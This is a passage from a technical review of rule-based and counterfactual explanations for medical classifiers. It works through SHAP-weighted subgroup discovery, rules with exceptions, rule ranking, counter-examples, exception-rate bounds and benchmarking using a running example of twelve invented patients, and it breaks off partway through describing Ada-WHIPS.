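A rule learner that sees only the classifier's output can pick a variable that merely accompanies the one that matters, as it did with age. Moranges and Guyet (2026) try to prevent this in *Amélioration de l’interprétabilité des explications de SHAP* by letting SHAP values steer the search. A SHAP value is a variable's share in moving one prediction away from the average prediction. Let F be the set of all M variables, and f(S) the average output when only the variables in the set S keep the patient's values. The value for variable j is then

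φⱼ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with j) − f(S)],

summed over all sets S that do not contain j. In words, it is the average change in output when j joins the variables already known, over every order in which they could join.

If we count "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, and fill in unknown variables from the rows of the twelve patients, the average output is 0.5. P5's output is 1, so the values for P5's variables must add up to 0.5. Creatinine gets 0.35, diabetes 0.26, the elective admission −0.11 and age 0. These values do not show the threshold of 1.5 or that diabetes matters only when creatinine is high.

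The rules come from subgroup discovery, a family of methods that look for groups in which a class is unusually common. Here the class is the classifier's prediction. The method rescales the SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, then scores each rule by a version of WRAcc that weights each patient by the sum of the values for the rule's variables. A beam search keeps the best candidates, and the user sets only the number of rules per class and the maximum number of conditions.

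To explain one patient, the method takes the global rules that the patient meets and drops any rule with a variable whose SHAP value for that patient is not positive. It sorts the rest by their average SHAP value. The evaluation also predicts a class by a vote of these rules, weighted by the same averages. Fidelity is the share of patients for whom the vote matches the classifier's prediction. Completeness is the share of patients with at least one rule left. Among those patients, coherence is the share whose remaining rules all give the same class.

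| Dataset | Classifier | Classes | Fidelity | Completeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | Random forest | 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Heart-attack | Decision tree | 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Covid19 | Logistic regression | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Obesity | Neural network | 7 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

These results use the settings that the paper judged best, with 10 or 20 rules per class and at most two or three conditions per rule. More rules raised completeness, and fidelity rose too before levelling off, but coherence fell because each new rule could contradict the others. Longer rules contradicted each other less but, except when the classifier was a tree, matched it less well. In the Framingham data, one in five explained patients would have rules for both classes in their explanation, and with seven classes, nearly one in three would have rules for more than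 one class.

P8 shows how this happens. Both "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" and "elective and no diabetes, so low" pass the filter if SHAP values count towards each rule's own class, because P8's creatinine pushes towards "high" (0.18) while the other two variables push harder towards "low" (0.36 and 0.32). The vote is correctly "low", but the physician still sees two contradictory rules. This may be less of a fault than the word "incoherent" suggests, because P8 has one reason for concern and two against, and a display that sorted them under "for" and "against" would be accurate.

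The rules themselves are less reassuring than their scores. The twenty Framingham rules, which concern heart disease, include "male, so disease" and "female, so no disease". These two rules together cover every patient, so high completeness is no achievement. Half of the ten rules for disease contain "no previous stroke" or "no diabetes", as in "hypertension and no previous stroke, so disease". Such a condition was probably included because it holds for most patients and so barely reduces the rule's coverage, but a doctor could read it as a claim that a stroke lowers the risk. Limits such as "systolic pressure at least 0.32" are on a rescaled range, so nobody could check them at the bedside. The paper points out that every rule has a positive WRAcc and a lift above 1, but this only means that the class each rule predicts is more common among the patients it covers than among all patients.

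The weighting can also let in variables that the classifier ignores. Age has a SHAP value of 0 for all twelve patients. Rescaling turns this 0 into the same positive number for every patient, so the weights cancel and the rule "age at least 65, so high" keeps its ordinary WRAcc of 0.125 and could appear in the global list. The filter for single patients removes this rule because it requires the original SHAP values to be above zero. Applying the same requirement to the global rules would be a simple fix.

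### General rules with exceptions

A designer can keep the short rule and attach its exception instead of replacing it with two longer rules. Trillo, Del Moral and colleagues (2026) build a classifier this way in *Explainable classifier with adaptive optimisation for medical data*. Their rules are the classifier itself rather than an explanation of another model, but the same structure would work for a surrogate trained on a classifier's output.

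The method first learns general rules with three fuzzy labels per variable. For creatinine values from 0.9 to 2.1, the labels would peak at 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1. It then learns a second group of rules with five labels, which peak at 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 and so can single out smaller groups. A rule from the second group becomes an exception to a general rule if it meets three requirements:

- The general rule covers every case that the exception covers.
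- The two rules give different classes.
- The exception's weight, a measure of its reliability, is at least as high as the general rule's.

Finally, a genetic algorithm decides which rules to keep and shifts the labels sideways by up to half a step.

Without the fuzzy labels, the general rule for the twelve patients is "creatinine at least 1.5, so high", with a precision of 86%. Its exception is "creatinine at least 1.5, elective and no diabetes, so low", which covers only P8 and has a precision of 100%. The shorter rule "elective and no diabetes, so low" does not qualify as an exception because it also covers P10, whose creatinine is only 0.9. A screen could show the general rule and its exception as one sentence: "High risk if creatinine is at least 1.5, unless the admission was planned and the patient does not have diabetes." This sentence agrees with the classifier on all twelve patients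 and on every other possible patient. It is also close to the way doctors talk about indications and contraindications.

The third requirement is the weak point, because a rule that covers a single patient always has a precision of 100% and can therefore overrule a general rule based on hundreds. Trillo and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum support, which requires a rule to apply to a large enough part of its class. This matters because their datasets are small, ranging from 106 to 830 cases. They describe all nine datasets as medical, although one, Ecoli, is about bacteria. They report matching or exceeding the accuracy of competing methods with fewer rules. This result is about prediction, so it doesn't show whether exceptions would also make a surrogate more faithful.

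### Rules mined from patients instead of the classifier

*Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (Luo, 2016), the best-developed medical work on showing rules next to a prediction, uses two separate models. One makes the prediction and can be arbitrarily complex. The other is a set of association rules, learned from past records rather than from the first model's output. Each rule links a combination of conditions to an outcome that often accompanies it. When the predictive model puts a patient at high risk, the software displays the bad-outcome rules whose conditions the patient meets. In *MedRule* (Costa and Ortale, 2025), rules of this type make the decision themselves.

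For a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within a year, Luo mined 9,948 patient records, using 80% for training. A rule could have at most four conditions. At least 1% of all patients had to meet them and develop diabetes, and at least half of the patients who met them had to develop it. The second figure, known in the field as confidence, is outcome precision. The search produced 178,814 rules. Luo removed longer rules that were no more precise than a shorter version, which left 16,193, and then those that were more precise by at most ten percentage points, which left 2,601. A diabetologist then marked the values that could plausibly go with diabetes, and 415 rules contained only those values.

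The 1% minimum is too high when the outcome is rare. In the asthma data used in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), only 3.6% of the training records led to a hospital visit for asthma in the following year, so a rule would have had to cover 28% of those records to qualify. Luo and colleagues therefore measured coverage only among patients with the bad outcome and set the minimum at 0.2%, or 23 records. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations* (Zeng, Arjomandi and Luo, 2022) applied the method to COPD, a chronic lung disease.

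| | Diabetes | Asthma | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 415 | 124,506 | 460,592 |
| Correct high-risk predictions "explained" | 87.4% | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Matching rules per patient, average | 42 | 974 | 13,880 |
| Matching rules per patient, maximum | 210 | 9,223 | 111,062 |

None of these is a small set. Zeng and colleagues count a prediction as "explained" if the patient meets at least one rule for the predicted outcome, which is not hard to achieve with hundreds of thousands of rules. The percentages also cover only correct predictions. In the asthma study, 77% of the patients whom the model flagged had no hospital visit for asthma in the following year, and a care manager looking at the screen cannot know which ones they are.

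A practical strength of the method is that clinicians can inspect the rules and attach actions to them before the patient arrives. For instance, a rule about twelve or more emergency visits comes with advice on better asthma control. In the asthma study, one clinician did this work within a day by going through 208 conditions instead of 124,506 rules.

However, if a classifier had learned something absurd, such as that asthma protects against complications, the clinician's filter would hide the evidence. In the diabetes study, the filter removed 84% of the remaining rules because they contained values that the expert did not consider plausible. Two other doctors later found about 98% of the surviving rules clinically meaningful, which is unsurprising after such a filter.

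### Ranking thousands of matching rules

Nobody reads 210 rules about one patient, and the diabetes study already proposed showing a handful with as few shared conditions as possible. The problem became pressing in asthma data from the University of Washington, where an average patient matched more than 5,000 rules. Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, therefore developed a score for choosing the top three:

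score = precision + coverage − length + 50 × novelty + 100 × actionable.

Precision here is outcome precision, and the coverage term is the logarithm of the rule's coverage among patients with the bad outcome. The method rescales precision, coverage and length to between 0 and 1 for each patient. "Actionable" is 1 if the rule comes with an intervention and 0 otherwise. Novelty is the average of e⁻⁵ᵗ over the rule's conditions, where t is the number of times a condition has appeared in higher-ranked rules. Novelty is 1 if all the conditions are new, and a condition that has appeared once contributes almost nothing.

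Under these weights, precision, coverage and length together can change the score by at most 3 points, while repeating one of five conditions lowers it by almost 10. Novelty therefore nearly always determines which rules are chosen after the first. For one patient, the first rule was "at least seven emergency visits related to asthma in the past year", and 76% of the patients who met it had another hospital visit for asthma. The figure was 58% for the second rule. The third rule had five conditions, among them "the patient is single", and its figure was 50%, the minimum allowed.

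Variety is sensible, since three versions of the same rule would waste space. Switching novelty off changed 44% of the conditions shown, while most other changes to the weights altered fewer than 20%. But the evidence for the ranking comes from eight patients whom Zhang and Luo selected as informative, and they do not compare the top three rules with what clinicians would have chosen.

### One rule, two patients, two predictions

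Luo and colleagues describe a paradox in their method. Two patients meet the same rule for a bad outcome, but the model correctly predicts a bad outcome for one and a good outcome for the other. The screen shows the rule as the reason for the first prediction and shows nothing for the second. It is hard to see why the rule is a reason in one case but not the other.

They reply that the software is working properly, because the second patient also has characteristics that the rule does not mention and that lower the risk again. P5 and P8 are an example. Both meet the condition of the rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so readmitted", which is right for five of seven patients and would pass the 50% requirement. P5 gets the rule as an explanation, but P8 gets none because an elective admission without diabetes offsets the high creatinine.

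The reply is right that a rule with exceptions can still be a reason, but it assumes that the classifier uses the rule's conditions, and nothing in the method checks this. The rule "Age at least 70 and diabetes, so readmitted" is right for all four patients who meet it, so P5's screen would show it as a reason for "high". Yet changing P5's age from 72 to 60 leaves the output at "high". P11 also meets the rule and did return to hospital, but the classifier outputs "low". P11's screen shows no rule, so the software hides the classifier's disagreement with a rule that was right.

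Most of these problems can be fixed while keeping the prepared interventions. A hospital could mine the same kind of rules from the classifier's output, print outcome precision next to precision, and show a matching rule even when the prediction is "low". The physician would then see that the rule applies to P8 but the classifier's prediction contradicts it.

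## Finding and showing counter-examples

P8 is also worth showing to physicians treating other patients. The classifier's output for P2, a 74-year-old emergency patient, is "high", and the screen shows the rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" with a precision of 86%. The physician can tell from the precision that the rule has exceptions, but not whether P2 resembles them. To find out, someone has to list the patients whom the rule covers but the classifier assigns to another class, rank them by similarity to P2, search for exceptions that don't appear among past patients, and decide whether to keep the rule.

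### From a list of exceptions to the closest one

Listing the counter-examples takes one pass through the records. According to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), the time to test an explanation against a sample grows only in proportion to the sample's size, even if the classifier is a black box. P8 is the only counter-example among the twelve patients. But in 10,000 discharges with the same proportions, the rule would cover 5,833 patients and have 833 counter-examples, so a display would have to show only a selection of them.

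The obvious counter-example to choose is the case most like the current patient. The Gower distance can measure this similarity in records that mix measurements and categories. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to pair cases from different classes. For a measurement, it divides the difference between two patients by the range in the data. For a category, it counts 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch (the formula printed in the paper reverses these two values). The distance is the average over all variables. P2 and P8 differ by 3/25 = 0.12 in age, 0 in creatinine, 1 in admission and 0 in diabetes, so their distance is 0.28.

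The looser rule "creatinine above 1.2, so high" has two counter-examples, P8 and P12. P12 is closer to P2, at a distance of 0.21, while P8 is closer to P5, at 0.32 compared with 0.71 for P12. P2's physician would therefore see P12 first, an emergency patient without diabetes whose creatinine of 1.3 is too low for this classifier to predict "high". Raising the limit to 1.5 removes P12 from the list and leaves P8. The ranking depends on debatable weights, because a different type of admission counts as much as the whole span of creatinine from 0.9 to 2.1. Clinicians may want to set these weights themselves.

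### P2 against P8

P2 and P8 both have a creatinine of 1.7 and no diabetes, but they differ by three years in age and in their type of admission. They get different classes, so a classifier that treats identical records alike must be reacting to at least one of these differences, though the table doesn't show which. We can find out by querying the classifier with altered versions of P2. Changing the age to 77 leaves the output at "high", while changing the admission to "elective" instead makes it "low".

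Of the seven patients the rule covers, the only exception is P8, one of the three elective patients. The rule holds for all four emergency patients, so the 86% figure does not mean that the rule has a 14% chance of being wrong about any given patient. P8 therefore gives the physician no reason to doubt the rule for P2, an emergency patient, but it does show that P2's "high" depends on the emergency admission as well as on the kidneys.

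Neither of these two patients has diabetes, so comparing them cannot show that diabetes matters. P5 and P8 are both elective patients with high creatinine, so showing P8 on P5's screen would draw attention to diabetes instead.

### Exceptions that nobody has observed

A rule that is consistent with the data may still fail for the next patient. The counterfactual search that GreedyRuleCF uses to build rules can also test finished rules. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* gives the example of a bank rule that ten open accounts always lead to a refusal. The bank may have only a handful of customers with ten accounts, but the search can invent more and vary their age, income and credit score.

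The search for counter-examples should try values across the whole range a rule allows, because holding the variables at the patient's own values can miss some. For example, the rule "creatinine at least 1.4 and emergency, so high" covers P1 to P4 and has no counter-example in the table. A search that keeps P2's creatinine at 1.7 finds none either. But an emergency patient with a creatinine of 1.45 also meets the rule, and the classifier gives that patient "low".

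Whoever maintains the rules then has to decide how to handle each counter-example. For P8, they can add "and emergency" to the rule, which suits P2's screen, or state P8 as an exception, which suits a description of the whole classifier because the rule then still covers P5 and P6.

Other rules cannot be repaired. "Age at least 65, so high" covers nine patients and has three counter-examples (P7, P8 and P11). P7 and P11 have normal creatinine, so the natural fix is to add "creatinine at least 1.5". The new rule covers exactly the same patients as the creatinine condition alone, so age adds nothing and the original rule should be dropped.

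A counter-example is still valid if its record contains a typing error. If someone had entered P8's creatinine wrongly, the classifier would still return "low" for the record as typed, so the rule would still be wrong about the classifier. An impossible record that the search program invented can be dismissed, because no physician will meet that patient.

### What it means to find none

The rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency, so high" covers four patients and has no counter-example among them. If the true share of exceptions is r, the chance that n independent covered cases include none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial has suffered a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to α and solve for r, which gives the highest rate that the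 data still allow:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, this is a 95% upper bound. The table also includes the shorter rule, which has one exception. Its bound comes from the full binomial formula.

| Covered cases | Counter-examples | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 7 | 1 | 52% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 700 | 0 | 0.43% |

By this measure, a precision of 4/4 is no better evidence than a precision of 6/7. Displaying them as "100%" and "86%" suggests a difference that so few patients cannot support. For samples of more than 30, 3/n is a good shortcut, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to people who review drug trials. It also advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they studied. Both questions also apply to a vendor's claim that a rule has no exceptions.

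The formula assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the cases. A search that requires data-consistency breaks this assumption because it discards every candidate rule with a counter-example. Every rule it keeps has no counter-examples in the data, so finding none proves little. Suppose a search tries 10,000 rules, each covering 700 people and wrong for 1% of the people it covers in the long run. The chance that one such rule has no exception among its 700 is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 0.088%. About nine of the 10,000 rules will pass by luck, and the formula would give each of them an upper bound of 0.43%, less than half the true rate of 1%. The credit-risk rule that held for all 700 people it covered came from such a search, so the 0.43% bound does not apply to it.

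A fresh sample solves this problem. The hospital fixes the rule, takes records that played no part in the search, and counts the covered cases and the exceptions among them. If 700 new covered cases include no exceptions, the bound of 0.43% is valid. Checking a rule against the classifier requires only the classifier's output, so the hospital can use next month's discharges without waiting 30 days to see which patients return.

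If the hospital tests ten rules on the fresh sample and displays only those that pass, it is again selecting rules using the data that tests them. Dividing α by ten corrects for this and raises the bound for 700 cases to 0.75%. Even with fresh data, five admissions of the same patient are not five independent cases, and a sample from one hospital doesn't show how well a rule holds at another.

### What makes a counterfactual useful

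Either of two single changes to P2's record can change its class: creatinine falling below 1.5 or the admission becoming elective. Researchers judge such counterfactuals by four criteria, and the two changes do well on some and badly on others.

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier gives the altered record a different class. This needs checking when the counterfactual comes from a surrogate, as the counterfactual rules of Guidotti and colleagues do. Both of P2's counterfactuals are valid.

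The second criterion is that a counterfactual should change little. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) distinguishes a weaker sense, in which no part of the change would be enough without the rest, from a stronger one, in which no other counterfactual changes fewer variables. For P1, an emergency patient with diabetes, changing both facts is minimal only in the weaker sense, because lowering the creatinine takes just one change. P2's counterfactuals need one change each, so they are minimal in both senses.

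An altered patient is plausible if such a patient could exist, and a real counter-example is useful evidence of that. If P2's admission had been elective, P2's record would differ from P8's only in age, by three years, so the altered patient is clearly possible.

A counterfactual is actionable if someone could bring about the change it describes. Software can enforce part of this through constraints. Bertossi's programs can leave out advice that requires a loan applicant to become younger, and *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* gives the example that a higher degree must add at least four years to a person's age. Satisfying such constraints does not make either of P2's counterfactuals a treatment. Doctors can try to lower creatinine, but relabelling an emergency admission as elective would change the output to "low" and leave P2 just as ill.

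A counterfactual can also seem unfair or inconsistent to someone who knows other cases. The same paper describes a man who is refused life insurance and learns that he would have been accepted as a non-smoker, although his friend smokes and has a policy. P2's physician might recall that P5 had a planned admission and was still "high". Printing the rule for P5 ("creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes") would explain why.

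### Changing one variable, or two or three

RaMiCo, the method of Gagliardi and colleagues, builds global rules from changes to a single variable. It pairs cases from different classes, choosing some near the class boundary, some from the centre of each class and some at random. For each variable on which the two records differ, it copies the value from one record to the other and reruns the classifier. With P2 and P8, copying the age leaves the class unchanged, but copying "elective" changes it from "high" to "low". RaMiCo then averages all successful changes to the same variable. From the pairs P1 and P7, P2 and P12, and P3 and P9, it would produce the rule that "high" becomes "low" if creatinine falls from 1.73 ± 0.12 to 1.13 ± 0.12. The rule is easy to read, but a clinician cannot tell from it that the limit is 1.5.

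Sometimes changing one variable isn't enough to change the classifier's output. P1 and P8 differ in all four variables, yet copying any one of P8's values into P1's record leaves the output at "high". Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When explaining individual cases, they partly get around it by collecting the changes found for similar cases and applying them together, which makes the rules longer.

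They tested how often following a rule changed the class as predicted, using two classifiers and five datasets. The data concerned incomes, cars, telephone customers and machines that make tissue paper, and none were medical. On average, RaMiCo succeeded in 73.7% of cases, LORE in 61.3%, and rules from a surrogate tree in 70.2%. On the telephone data, every method failed more than half the time. RaMiCo also scores each altered record by how easily random cuts separate it from the real data. The average scores were close to those of ordinary records, though an average can hide a few very odd ones.

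*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) describes an algorithm that can change several variables but is designed to keep the changes few. It picks the variables using a map of which characteristics occur together in 38 training patients. Once the class has changed, the algorithm restores the original values one by one and keeps each restoration that does not change the class back. The paper compares the result with four older methods on 60 cases.

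| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Class changed | Variables changed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isa and colleagues | Map of characteristics, then restoration | 100% | 2.37 |
| NICE | Copies values from the nearest case of the other class until the output changes | 100% | 11.87 |
| FACE | Returns the nearest case of the other class | 100% | 55.68 |
| Wachter-style search | Takes small steps that raise the other class's probability | 98.3% | 61.62 |

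The fourth comparison method, DiCE, looks for a varied set of counterfactuals and changed the class in only a third of cases.

The figure of 2.37 is less impressive than it looks, because it depends more on the restoration step than on the map. The average was 5.05 without restoration and 3.32 without the map. NICE was tested without restoration, although the step could easily be added to it. The success rate is perfect by design, because the algorithm copies values from a real case whenever its own search fails.

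The data raise more serious doubts. Isa and colleagues call the two classes "benign" and "malignant", but everyone in the dataset has invasive breast cancer, and the classes separate lower from higher risk. They define high risk using tumour stage, lymph nodes, metastasis and receptor status, and list all of these as inputs, along with whether the patient has since died. The paper gives the number of patients as 312 in one place and 500 in another, and the number of inputs as 180 and then 62. Isa and colleagues did not measure plausibility, and no clinician judged the counterfactuals. The study supports undoing unnecessary changes as a way to shorten a counterfactual with little computation, but it offers little evidence that oncologists would find the remaining changes credible.

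### When a small change is too small

The smallest change that alters the output usually leaves the patient just across the boundary. At a creatinine of 1.49, the classifier would output "low" for P2, but the next blood sample could easily reverse that. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user choose how confident the classifier should be about the altered record.

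The classifier is a Tsetlin machine, which decides by a vote among many "and" rules. In this version, the conditions of each rule can vary from one prediction to the next, with probabilities learned in training. One patient in the data was 56, had breast cancer surgery in 1965 and had nine cancerous lymph nodes. The classifier predicted that this patient would not survive five years. The search lowered the number of cancerous nodes from nine to four with a target confidence of 50%, and to two with a target of 85%.

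Both altered records satisfy a rule that favours survival, "age at most 73 and at most four positive nodes". But there is a probability of about 0.225 that the node limit tightens to three, in which case the record with four nodes loses the rule's vote and the record with two keeps it. Neither node count is a treatment goal, since a patient with two positive nodes has less advanced disease.

To measure this fragility, Abeyrathna and colleagues made 50 slightly altered copies of each counterfactual and counted how many kept the new class. On three of their four datasets, raising the target confidence from 50% to 85% increased that share from 22–52% to 93–100%. On the fourth, the breast cancer data, the share was 100% at both targets, so the test did not detect the weakness in their own example, perhaps because it averages over many draws of the rules. Counterfactuals for the 50% target on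 that dataset also had an average confidence of 88%, far above the target. With only ten cases per dataset, the study illustrates the problem but gives only a rough estimate of how much a higher target helps.

### Starting from the doctor's hypothesis

All of these methods start from the classifier's prediction. *Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for thyroid disease that starts from the clinician's hypothesis instead. The clinician examines the patient and enters overactive thyroid, underactive thyroid or neither. The software then shows the patient's record alongside similar cases of the same class, counter-examples from each of the other two classes and a chart of the most influential variables. It makes no recommendation, and the clinician can then decide or try another hypothesis.

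In one example, a 77-year-old patient had a TSH of 0.1. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a high value suggests an underactive gland. The counter-examples for an underactive thyroid had TSH values of 8.0 and 6.2, with small changes in other features. A doctor who had suspected that diagnosis would see at once how far the patient was from it.

These counter-examples are counterfactuals generated by DiCE. It also generates the "similar cases" by looking for small changes that keep the class the same. The generated records need not match any real patient. One made the patient four years younger, a change that has nothing to do with the thyroid. The screen should label these records as artificial, because doctors may mistake "cases" for patients a colleague has treated.

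The idea appealed to the clinicians involved. Radiology staff said in interviews that they already reason this way when they ask colleagues for a second opinion. But only one endocrinologist tried the prototype, in a 90-minute online session meant to gather ideas, and nobody measured whether it improved diagnoses.

### Too many exceptions, and real patients on the screen

Too many counter-examples could overload a busy doctor. The endocrinologist suggested showing three by default when the thyroid seems normal and five when disease is likely, with the option to change the number. The radiology team preferred one example for each of five possible diagnoses. Both answers suggest showing a handful of examples that differ from one another. If all 833 counter-examples to the creatinine rule in the larger hospital turn out to be elective patients without diabetes, one sentence and one patient could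 represent them all.

Exceptions can also confuse physicians, who may conclude that the classifier is erratic when they see P2 rated "high" and P8 rated "low" with the same creatinine. To prevent this, the explanation should print the difference along with the case, as in "same creatinine, but planned admission; output low". *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* does something similar for signals. It draws a real case from the opposite class as a dotted line over the patient's own signal, so that experts can see where the two differ, and prints the rule's reliability and coverage in a small box. Leaving exceptions out is also risky. Rubegni and colleagues cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation made people accept wrong recommendations, and a rule without visible exceptions seems likely to add to that effect.

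Privacy is harder to settle. P8 is useful because it is a real patient's record, so the physician can learn that this patient stayed out of hospital, which no generated record could show. But removing the name may not be enough to protect the patient. Staff in a small hospital might recognise a 77-year-old with a planned admission and a creatinine of 1.7. Some counterfactual methods have the same problem. FACE, for example, returns a real patient's complete record. Rubegni and colleagues' radiology partners anonymised their data before anyone built software on it, which protects patients during development but does not decide what a ward screen may show later.

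For P2, the screen needs to show only P8's creatinine, type of admission, diabetes status, output and outcome. It can leave out the date and replace the age with a range such as 75 to 79. Staff who already have access to P8's chart could open it from there, and everyone else would see only the comparison.

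## Comparing rule-learning methods

Most of the methods described so far outperformed others in the papers that introduced them. In those papers, LORE gave more consistent rules than Anchors, LUX had the best ranks, and ReasonX was faster than Anchors. These results cannot be combined into one ranking because the papers used different classifiers, data and scores.

### What a fair comparison requires

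Methods being compared should all explain the same trained classifier. Hatwell and colleagues used two classifiers when they compared Ada-WHIPS, their method for boosted trees, with Anchors. Anchors needs variables already cut into intervals, so they trained a second classifier for it on data cut at the quartiles. On thyroid data, the classifier explained by Ada-WHIPS was right for 97% of test patients and the one explained by Anchors for 80%, so the two methods described models that behaved quite differently.

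A fair comparison also requires the same candidate conditions and the same limit on rule length for every method. Otherwise, a method that can set the creatinine threshold at 1.5 could beat one restricted to the clinical limit of 1.2, even if it searches no better.

Rules need to be scored on data that wasn't used to find them. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, measured how well rule sets matched three types of classifier on 30 datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, the rule "high if creatinine is at least 1.5, otherwise low" agrees with the invented classifier on 11 of 12 patients, and chance would give 6 of 12, so kappa is (11/12 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 0.83. One of the study's learners reached a kappa of 0.99 to 1.00 on the training data but only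 0.82 to 0.83 on new cases. Repeating the whole procedure with new splits and random seeds shows how much of one method's lead over another is due to chance.

Slow methods can leave a comparison with missing results. Hatwell and colleagues have LORE results for only five of nine datasets because LORE needed 25 to 30 minutes per patient on their readmission data and more than two hours on a household survey. Kozielski and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 datasets from one comparison because Anchors took too long. An average over the remaining datasets leaves out these failures, so a comparison should report them next to the running time.

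### Agreement with the classifier and with real outcomes

A study that reports only "accuracy" can rank explanations in the wrong order. Both rules in the table cover four patients.

| Rule for "high" | Precision | Outcome precision |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Age at least 70 and diabetes | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The first rule describes the classifier without error, but it covers P6, who stayed out of hospital. The second covers four patients who returned to hospital, but the classifier rated one of them (P11) "low" and does not use age. Averaging the two columns would give the rules the same score and hide this difference. A physician who wants to know why the software flagged a patient needs the first rule, while a team designing a follow-up programme might prefer the second.

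Training rules on the classifier's output should favour the first kind, but the benefit varies by classifier. For support vector machines, Kozielski and colleagues found a kappa of 0.83 to 0.84 on new cases when the rules came from the classifier's decisions, and 0.72 to 0.77 when they came from the real labels. For random forests and XGBoost, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.84 either way. These two classifiers had probably learned their training labels almost perfectly, so replacing the labels with their decisions changed little. The replacement should help more when the rules are learned from records the classifier has not seen in training.

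### Counting rules and conditions

The simplest measures of complexity are the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For sets of rules, it is also useful to measure overlap and contradiction. Overlap is the share of patients who meet more than one rule. For the rules "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" and "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes", it is 2/12 (P1 and P3). Contradiction is the share who meet rules for different classes. It is 0 for this pair, but 1/12 for "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" and "elective and no diabetes, so low", because both cover P8. Overlap slows the reader a little. Contradiction is a more serious problem because the physician gets two different predictions for the same patient.

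Counts from an ordered list and an unordered set are not comparable, because a rule in a list applies only if all earlier rules have failed. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure for this called CREP, short for Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability:

CREP = Σ (number of conditions for rule r) × (share of training cases that rule r covers).

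The table compares three explanations that agree with the invented classifier on all twelve patients. In an ordered list, each rule's condition count includes the conditions of all rules above it. In an unordered set, each rule's count includes only its own conditions, but the default's count includes the conditions of every rule.

| Form | Conditions printed | Calculation | CREP |
|---|---|---|---|
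| Ordered list (below 1.5, low; otherwise emergency, high; otherwise diabetes, high; otherwise low) | 3 | (5×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 + 1×3)/12 | 1.83 |
| Decision tree, one rule per path | 9 | (5×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 + 1×3)/12 | 1.83 |
| Unordered set of two rules, otherwise low | 4 | (4×2 + 4×2 + 6×4)/12 | 3.33 |

The list looks a third as long as the tree, but a reader makes the same checks in both. The unordered set scores worst because CREP counts all four conditions for each of the six patients under the default. This overstates the work here, since a creatinine of 1.1 rules out both rules and the physician needs only one check for that patient instead of four.

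The paper compared five learners on ten datasets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses boosted trees into an ordered list, had the best average rank for AUC and for the number of rules. An ordinary decision tree and Re-RX, which extracts rules from a neural network, did better on CREP, but Re-RX had the worst average rank for AUC. The researchers who ran the comparison had also written the Re-RX software they tested. Tuning rewarded having fewer rules, and halving the number counted as much as gaining four points of AUC. It did not reward a low CREP, so tuning for CREP could have changed the order.

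### What happens without P8

A single patient can change the rules a learner returns. Without P8, a learner that adds conditions until a rule has no exceptions stops at "if creatinine is at least 1.5, then high", which covers six patients. With P8, it adds the condition "emergency" and then needs a second rule to cover P5 and P6. The first explanation uses one variable and the second uses that variable and two others, so the Jaccard coefficient between the two sets of variables is 0.33, although eleven of the twelve records are the same.

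A common test of stability is to draw a new training set of the same size at random, with replacement, and rerun the learner. A draw of twelve from these patients misses P8 with probability (11/12)¹², or 35%, so in about a third of the runs the explanation would include neither admission type nor diabetes. Changing the random seed or slightly altering a patient's values tests other kinds of stability, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

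Hatwell and colleagues use "stability" differently, to mean a precision score that penalizes narrow rules. They divide the number of covered cases with the rule's class by the number of covered cases plus the number of classes. "Creatinine at least 1.5", with 6/(7 + 2), and the version with "emergency", with 4/(4 + 2), both score 0.67. A rule that fits a single patient has a precision of 100% but scores only 0.33.

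### Reading rules out of boosted trees

Ada-WHIPS uses this score to build its rules. It works only for AdaBoost, which trains hundreds of shallow decision trees one after another, each concentrating on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The trees then vote. With two classes, the standard weight of a tree's vote is log((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate, so a tree that is wrong 20% of the time has a weight of 1.39 and one that is wrong 40% of the time has 0.41. Ada-WHIPS finds a rule in four steps:

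1. It follows the patient's path through every tree and keeps the trees that voted for the class the classifier gave.
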